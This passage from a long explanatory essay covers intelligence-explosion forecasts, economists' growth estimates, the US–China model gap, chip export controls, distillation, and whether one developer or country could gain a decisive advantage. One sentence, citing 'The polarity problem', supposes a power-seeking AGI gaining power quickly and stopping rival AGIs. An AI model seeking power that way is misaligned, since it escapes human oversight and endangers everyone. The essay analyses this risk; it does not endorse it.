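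The software estimate matters most for speed, since a software explosion would need no new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of human researchers grows, and conclude that software is probably improving faster. A related estimate of λ/β, adjusted for other kinds of progress, is 1.2. But the range is 0.4 to 3.6, which is consistent with software progress either exploding or slowing down, so about 50% is a fair estimate of the chance of an explosion.

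The case for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. Any improvement in the robots then pushes this feedback loop past the threshold for accelerating growth, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, before progress slows. Further progress depends on new chips and factories, and becomes extremely fast only later. They also describe a gradual scenario, in which software progress never accelerates by itself, and a rapid one, in which a large software explosion shortens the delays in making chips. They consider a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence in hours or days very unlikely,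 because training alone takes months.

### A century of progress in ten years

An explosion in AI research would matter much more if it spread to the rest of science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They start by comparing human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year, with the AI population, which was growing 25-fold a year when they wrote. They got the second figure by multiplying the growth in computing power available for running AI, about 2.5-fold a year, by the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability, about tenfold a year.

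While AI contributes little to research, growth in its contribution hardly affects total research effort. Once AI does as much research as humans do, its growth largely determines how fast the total grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, which means nearly doubling every year. A tenfold increase would fall far short because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, developers can't make training runs any larger and software progress never accelerates by itself, yet research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which leaves a lot of room for error. The scenario assumes, however, that AI reaches parity with human researchers in the first place, and that thinking can replace most of the other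 things research needs.

AGI would speed up some fields more than others. In medicine, AI could search existing data for new treatments and simulate how a drug moves through the body, but people would still have to take the drug in trials, and some side effects take years to appear. Mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments and could move much faster.

AGI could directly benefit robotics, which is partly a software problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse judged in early 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. They expect AI to improve how robots are controlled and mass production to lower their price. As a precedent, they cite solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Good enough robots could make parts, assemble more robots and build new factories with little human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse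 call the result an industrial explosion and think output might double every few years or even months.

This would take a great deal of energy, but plenty is available. Human energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the world could use a hundred times as much by collecting about 1% of that sunlight. At much larger scales, waste heat becomes a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even without greenhouse gases.

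Institutions would find it hardest to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In another version of the thought experiment, the dates stay the same but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. With AGI, courts and legislatures would have AI advisers, but elections would still follow a fixed calendar and people would still need time to think and argue.

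### Tasks that stay slow

Many economists doubt that faster research in some fields would transform the whole economy. Jones, whose equation the explosion models use, is one of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Over the same period, the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

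Jones's explanation is that progress is limited by weak links, the steps that AI has not yet automated. A computer can do a vast calculation in a moment, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a year. If AI makes five of them instantaneous, the project takes five years, which is only twice as fast. If AI makes nine instantaneous, the project takes one year, which is ten times as fast. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few stages, so *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

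Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that for individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. In a talk about the paper, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute about half of past economic growth to automation. Growth still stayed steady, because the tasks that remained slow held back the rest.

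MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall technological progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade even if particle physics and medicine made no progress. This argument works for counting discoveries but less well for economic growth, because advances in one field, such as mathematics, can't replace the new drugs that patients need. Their other reply seems stronger. If experiments are scarce, AI researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the best ones and studying the results. Companies would also have good reason to build more laboratories and automate them.

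AI research has bottlenecks of its own. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that adding researchers can speed up progress only so much, though the usual models set no limit. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. A million AI researchers would have similar trouble, since some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and the researchers must avoid repeating each other's work. If they all thought alike, they might also miss the same things. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

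Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Its speed depends on whether the tools for dividing and combining research improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows. If the tools lag, the explosion is slower. If they lag far enough, growth rises to a higher rate and stays there. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

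In a 2025 paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the whole process, and that hardware will run into physical limits. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Since an intelligence explosion would be extraordinary, he wants correspondingly strong evidence for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who take the possibility seriously, count his paper among the strongest against it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

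The equations already allow for ideas getting harder to find, so what matters is the size of the effect. Ord answers the point about chess by noting that the standard Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, so progress that looks linear in ratings is exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because an estimate of λ/β anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 is far too uncertain to establish that software will improve itself explosively.

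Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) address bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* with a model in which discoveries in one sector help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Jones would presumably agree with that condition but doubt that AI will meet it soon. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long the remaining tasks will take to automate, which can't be determined from past growth rates.

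### The view that institutions set the pace

Even if AI could do almost every task, people would still have to decide to use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. It argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention. Even with a better model, a hospital would still need evidence, insurance and staff training before it could let AI make a diagnosis.

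Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but think that how quickly it has effects will depend on human and organisational change. They use drug development as an example. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly tend to ignore clinical trials, while sceptics cite the trials as an obstacle without asking how to speed them up. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. On this view, a country could speed up its growth by reforming its institutions, whether or not it had the best AI.

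They also question whether AI can automate its own development soon. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and the result may soon change.

The other evidence from 2026 may not apply to work that is hard to verify. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was about as verifiable as a task can be, and METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic has the same limitation. The feedback loop could therefore be strong for programming and mathematics but much weaker for deciding what to study. If so, human judgement would be one of the weak links Jones describes, even inside the AI companies.

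However, institutions might slow some fields more than others. A regulator can delay a drug for years, but private companies need few permissions to do AI research. Software could therefore advance quickly while hospitals and power grids changed slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a similar fear. They think the parts of society that can't speed up include the ones that must decide what to do about AI.

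### What AI researchers and economists expect

In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the 2,778 respondents on average gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half also saw at least an even chance that technology would develop over ten times faster within five years of that point. The answers depended heavily on the wording, though. When asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents on average gave an even chance by 2116. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how economies absorb AI.

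Economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected predictions about the United States from economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists and 52 AI experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private long-run forecasts of about 1.7%.

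InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the economists, on average, gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even when the researchers asked them to assume extremely rapid progress, their growth forecast for 2050 rose to only 3.5% a year, according to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). At that rate an economy doubles in about 20 years, whereas in a growth explosion it might double in one year.

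Growth forecasts vary widely depending on how much work they assume AI can automate. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result from Jones and Tonetti in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

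*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), tests this assumption by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only helps human workers. In the other, AI agents can also replace workers and researchers, and their owners can copy them. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth pull up the average, and the median difference is 2.6 points. Runs in which agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce have an advantage of 25 points or more by 2045, while those with only partial automation gain far less. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and do what their owners want, and leaves out most of the costs of the transition, so the figures are closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

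## What decides how many developers reach AGI

In Sytsma's simulated economy, the owners of AI agents can copy them as often as they like. The number of owners in a real economy would depend on how much it costs to build AGI and how easily others can copy it. High costs keep most organisations out, but copying lets some catch up a few months later. The number also depends on how long after the first AGI you count. Many developers might have AGI within a decade, but only the earliest few could influence what happens in the first year.

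### What keeps the field small

A developer pays for training before its model has any users. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. In November 2026, renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost about $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each chip does 10^15 useful calculations a second, training Grok 4 would take about 140 million chip-hours and cost about $1 billion at that price.

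Anthropic earns $1 billion in less than six days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year by August. Moonshot would need more than three years to earn $1 billion at the rate of $300 million a year that NDTV relayed for June. That sum pays only for the final training run. A developer must also pay for staff, failed experiments and the chips that serve its users.

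Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which own the largest datacentres, are spending far more. Together they plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this pays for ordinary cloud services, but much of it buys computing power for AI developers. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States but only $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The Chinese government makes up some of the difference. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the government spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

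Even a rich newcomer can't immediately buy everything it needs. Advanced chips are scarce, and Nvidia dominates the market for them. Datacentres also need a lot of electricity. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, where residents in several places are protesting against new datacentres. American developers are therefore more likely to run short of power, while Chinese developers are more likely to run short of chips. Talent is less of an obstacle for China. CFR reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, and 32% for American ones.

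Success also gives existing developers resources that newcomers lack. Income from users pays for more computing power, which helps train better models, and those attract more users. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a report on AI competition, calls this a hardware moat. Automated research could have a similar effect, because a developer can use its best model internally for months before anyone else can rent it. Even if these advantages don't make the lead grow, a newcomer has to pay for resources that the leader gets from its own customers and automated researchers.

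### How capability spreads

Matching an earlier model is much cheaper than building it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of general ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for Grok 4, Moonshot used about one eighty-sixth as much computing power to train Kimi K2.5. Renting that much at November's price would cost about $12 million, or two weeks of Moonshot's revenue. Later developers have better algorithms and data, they know the goal is achievable, and other companies have already paid for many of the failed experiments.

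Published research spreads some of this knowledge. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in 2017. Companies are now more secretive. According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Staff who change jobs still take unpublished knowledge with them, including which methods failed. Staff who leave can also start a new frontier developer, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

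Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. For example, a developer might collect thousands of worked solutions to programming problems, so that its own model can learn from them instead of having to find solutions by trial and error. The developer still needs a capable model to start with, and the stronger model's owner can try to detect and block the questions.

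People disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the commentator 佘 (2026), argues that distillation can help a developer catch up but not take the lead. Moonshot attributes the gains in its July model, Kimi K3, to original changes in the model's design. 佘 adds that Moonshot released the better K3.1 Pro in October, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it doesn't show that Moonshot could build a new model from scratch under those defences. A source told The Business Times that such defences had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the Chinese developers' progress, but losing it seems to slow some of them down.

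Open-weight models spread capability even more directly, because another developer can use the finished model as a starting point for its own. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported that American companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen consider this a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

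Theft could do the same for a closed model. A thief who copied the weights, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*, would avoid the cost of training, but would still need chips to run the model and might not learn how to train its successor.

### One developer, a few or many

A simple calculation shows how high costs and copying together affect the number of developers. Suppose that customers pay AI developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and that equally good developers share this money. If each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, roughly the price of ten training runs like Grok 4's, the market can support six. A seventh would leave each with less than $9 billion. If the cost rises to $50 billion, the market can support only one.

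Now suppose a copier can match the frontier a few months late for $500 million a year. Half of the customers switch to copies, which bring in a fifth as much profit per customer. Frontier developers then share $30 billion, and copiers share $6 billion, enough to cover the costs of twelve copiers.

| Yearly cost of staying at the frontier | Frontier developers without copying | Frontier developers with copying | Copiers |
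|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6 | 3 | Up to 12 |
| $25 billion | 2 | 1 | Up to 12 |
| $50 billion | 1 | 0 | Up to 12, while there is something new to copy |

Copying therefore increases the number of capable developers but reduces the number that can afford to go first. In the last row, sales can't pay for frontier development. Progress would then depend on somebody willing to lose money, such as a government, a company with other profits or investors who expect AGI to be worth trillions of dollars. Such backers could also support more frontier developers than the table shows, while a government could reduce the number by merging projects. If copying became nearly free, anyone with enough chips could have AGI, and the dangers of very many AGIs would matter more than those of a few.

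The market shares and profits in this example are invented, but the difference in price is realistic. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks that both could reliably solve. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on the tasks it shared with an older Claude model, which cost $12.50.

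### How far apart the developers are

Researchers usually measure a gap by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. This is difficult because scores jump with each new model and rarely match exactly. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer depends on whether you compare the follower with the next model above it, the next one below it or a smooth trend line.

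The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In the index's spring 2026 data, OpenAI's best model was less than three points ahead of Google's. That lead is equal to a little over two months of progress at that rate, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including some private ones that developers can't train on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Two other papers cover open models more generally. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models using Epoch AI's index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,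 2026) counts the days it took open models to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

| Comparison | Source | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | Spring 2026 | About 2 months |
| United States and China | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| United States and DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months |
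| United States and GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Closed and open models | Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Closed and open models, hacking only | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Because the best open models are Chinese, the gap between closed and open models is now about the same as the gap between American and Chinese models. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

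Observers disagree about whether China has already caught up with the United States. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the newest American models in a test of building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Kimi K3* that the model did better on tests than in practice, and that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

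Government tests of hacking ability support the more cautious view. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On another test, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on a target in any of 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20 of 41. A model can lead at one kind of work while trailing by months at another.

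Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is closer to the frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of standardised tests in October. On three new hacking tests, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open models and the frontier in hacking has broadly held since July. Open models are still improving very quickly, because a steady gap means they are keeping pace with the frontier.

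### Restricting access to chips

The United States has tried for years to put China further behind in AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. Chinese developers got around this by renting the chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for chips in overseas datacentres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Zhipu had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

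Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose that Moonshot's models are always four months behind when they come out. With a release every six months, the gap grows to ten months just before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release every year, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. In practice, a company with less computing power would probably also be further behind at each release.

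However, scarcity gives developers a strong reason to use their chips more efficiently. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the company claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. The rule might also make computing power cheaper for everyone else. The Business Times reports that Asian datacentres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of a B300 chip fell by 7% in the weeks after the end of October. It is too early to tell whether the rule will reduce the number of frontier developers or only delay some of them.

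### Why the same gap could matter much more later

At today's pace, four months of progress adds about five points on Epoch AI's index. That is less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. A customer might notice a five-point difference, but it is unlikely to let one country dictate to another.

If AI made the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader would gain about 47 points on the index in four months. OpenAI took three years to gain 33 points, going from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. A follower might still be using something like GPT-4 while the leader had the equivalent of a model from years in the future. The index may not work over such a large range, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

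The gap might not stay at four months. If the follower's research also became ten times as fast, work that used to take four months would take about 12 days. Some delays would shrink less, because training a model takes months and a developer with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers. The follower also needs an AI good enough to do the research, and the leader may have had one privately for some time. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, argues that in a race to self-improvement, the best internal models matter more than the released ones. It points out that Anthropic had its Mythos model in February 2026, two months before outsiders could try it.

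Most copying today also depends on what the leader sells or publishes. For example, a follower needs to be able to query a model to distil it. During an intelligence explosion, a leader might earn more by keeping its best model for its own research, as the fictional OpenBrain does. Rivals would then have to rely on theft, former employees and their own discoveries. If today's gaps lasted until the first AGI, two or three American companies could reach AGI within a few months of each other, with a Chinese developer following within the year. If the leader sped up and stopped selling its best models, it could be far beyond AGI by the time the second developer reached it.

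## When an early lead grows and when it fades

Whether the first developer of AGI can use its lead to dominate everyone else depends on how fast its AI improves and how soon others catch up. Bostrom's view, described earlier, is that a very fast takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, favours a single winner. *The polarity problem* argues that if the first power-seeking AGI gains power quickly compared with the delay before the second one appears, it can probably stop the second from ever becoming a threat.

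### Could a slow takeoff still have one winner?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that a slow takeoff is more likely to leave several actors with AGI, partly because a company that had developed it commercially would probably license out copies. This would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump far above the earlier trend. It doesn't find the arguments for expecting one from AGI compelling, though it doesn't rule them out.

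The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a related criticism in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He thought people making the classic arguments often imagined a "brain in a box", a single general system that appears suddenly in a world with nothing like it. If AI becomes more general step by step, other systems will be nearly as capable when the first one reaches human level.

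In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed the claim that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought the team could manage with less, because it could steal what it needed or build just enough to defeat the world's armies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought that such a valuable firm was more likely to have its own assets seized than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump could produce a winner, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

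Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's own forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, thirty years of progress made an enormous difference in war. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might give as large an advantage as thirty years did then. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

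The German example is probably exaggerated, since an army from 1939 would have run short of fuel and parts that the economy of 1910 couldn't supply. The argument could hold without that exact comparison, but only if there is a reason to think that one project could get so far ahead without producing more ideas than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo answered that projects can keep secrets. If each project publishes some of its ideas and hoards the rest, everyone can use the published ones, so the leader only has to hoard more than any other single project to stay ahead. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from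 leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project.

A few months later, he concluded that he had made a serious mistake by confusing leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose the leader has 20 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains ten ideas a year, so it is two years behind. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs only about ten weeks to gain those 20 ideas. To stay two years ahead, the leader would now have to be 200 ideas ahead, which is very difficult if most of its progress comes from published work that its rivals can also read.

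On this corrected view, faster progress shrinks both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. World domination would then be almost as hard as it was during the Industrial Revolution, unless the leader did a large share of the world's research itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

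### How one country could outgrow the others

A country might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. His conclusions are tentative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

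If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If AGI makes growth hyperbolic, an economy's growth rate rises as it gets bigger, so the larger economy's lead grows. The table applies the hyperbolic formula introduced earlier, with a feedback strength of k = 0.03, to two economies that don't trade or copy each other's technology.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
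|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.59 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 to 1 |
| 33 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 to 1 |

The larger economy starts by growing at 3% a year and the smaller one at 1.5%. By year 30, they are growing at 30% and 2.7%. The smaller economy follows the same path about 33 years later, so its lag in time never grows. The ratio of their sizes still rises sharply because the larger economy grows so much faster each year.

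The formula eventually gives infinite output, but Davidson's argument doesn't need growth to go that far. He estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy. He thinks AI and robots could eventually make doubling times much shorter, perhaps weeks.

### Why the others might keep up

Trade weakens the argument considerably. Countries that trade extensively benefit from one another's growth, so they behave more like a single large economy. Suppose the larger economy in the table faces three of the smaller ones, which trade freely with each other. Together they start at 1.5, so they grow faster than the larger economy does alone. By year 20 they produce 15 while it produces 2.5.

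A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow everyone else by itself. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half if it led in AI, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar gain would give the United States about 70%. (A share of one quarter can't grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies already have more than half.

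Even a country with more than half of the world's output would depend on other countries for essential goods. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would take a long time to rediscover how to make those machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's output and be on course to outgrow the others. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover from the fall in about 19 months. The leader could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

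This reply assumes that both sides would suffer about equally. But a leader that relied on foreign chip factories might lose much more than its trading partners did, and its share of world output could fall below half just when it needed a majority.

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made it much easier for others to build similar systems, partly because it included a graph showing how performance improved with more computation. A rival could also buy a leader's robot and take it apart.

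AGI would also need factories, materials and human workers, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI might direct German workers to use German machines to build better robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this help, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. A single American AI company could charge more, but the manufacturing would still happen in Germany.

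To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. That would make Americans poorer in the short run, and many would dislike holding back other democracies. Davidson thinks a government might do it anyway if a small group had seized power and used obedient AIs to run the state. The United States and its allies seem more likely to try to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending today's restrictions on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

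Such a bloc would also set a dangerous precedent. Suppose that 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson argues that they might join anyway, because a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, AI might help its members make binding promises, and some could accept the risk. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

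Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the resources in space.

### One company against the world

Davidson finds it "surprisingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the world, though this would be even harder than for a country. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also have to keep its government from intervening, by lobbying, fighting in court or making officials dependent on its services.

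The company would then have to turn its lead in thinking into a lead in machines and factories before its monopoly ended. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for any company to buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine more months before a rival catches up. If its robots and factories double every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. If they double once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it ends up with only $1.7 trillion and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion.

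Davidson later revised the essay to say that the company's AI would probably be well beyond AGI by this stage, because a software intelligence explosion would have come first. This makes faster doubling more plausible. Even so, a government that noticed one company building more industry than the rest of the world combined would have an obvious military reason to stop it. The company's main advantage is that it can choose to make only the deals that help it dominate, whereas a country contains many businesses that want to sell to foreigners.

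### A model of two rival economies

Davidson's argument doesn't establish how much diffusion it would take to keep rivals from falling behind. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 RAND report by Tobias Sytsma, studies this question with a model of a leading economy and a following one. A country has a decisive economic advantage when feedback makes its early lead widen instead of fade. The advantage is in resources, so a country could have it without being able or willing to make others obey.

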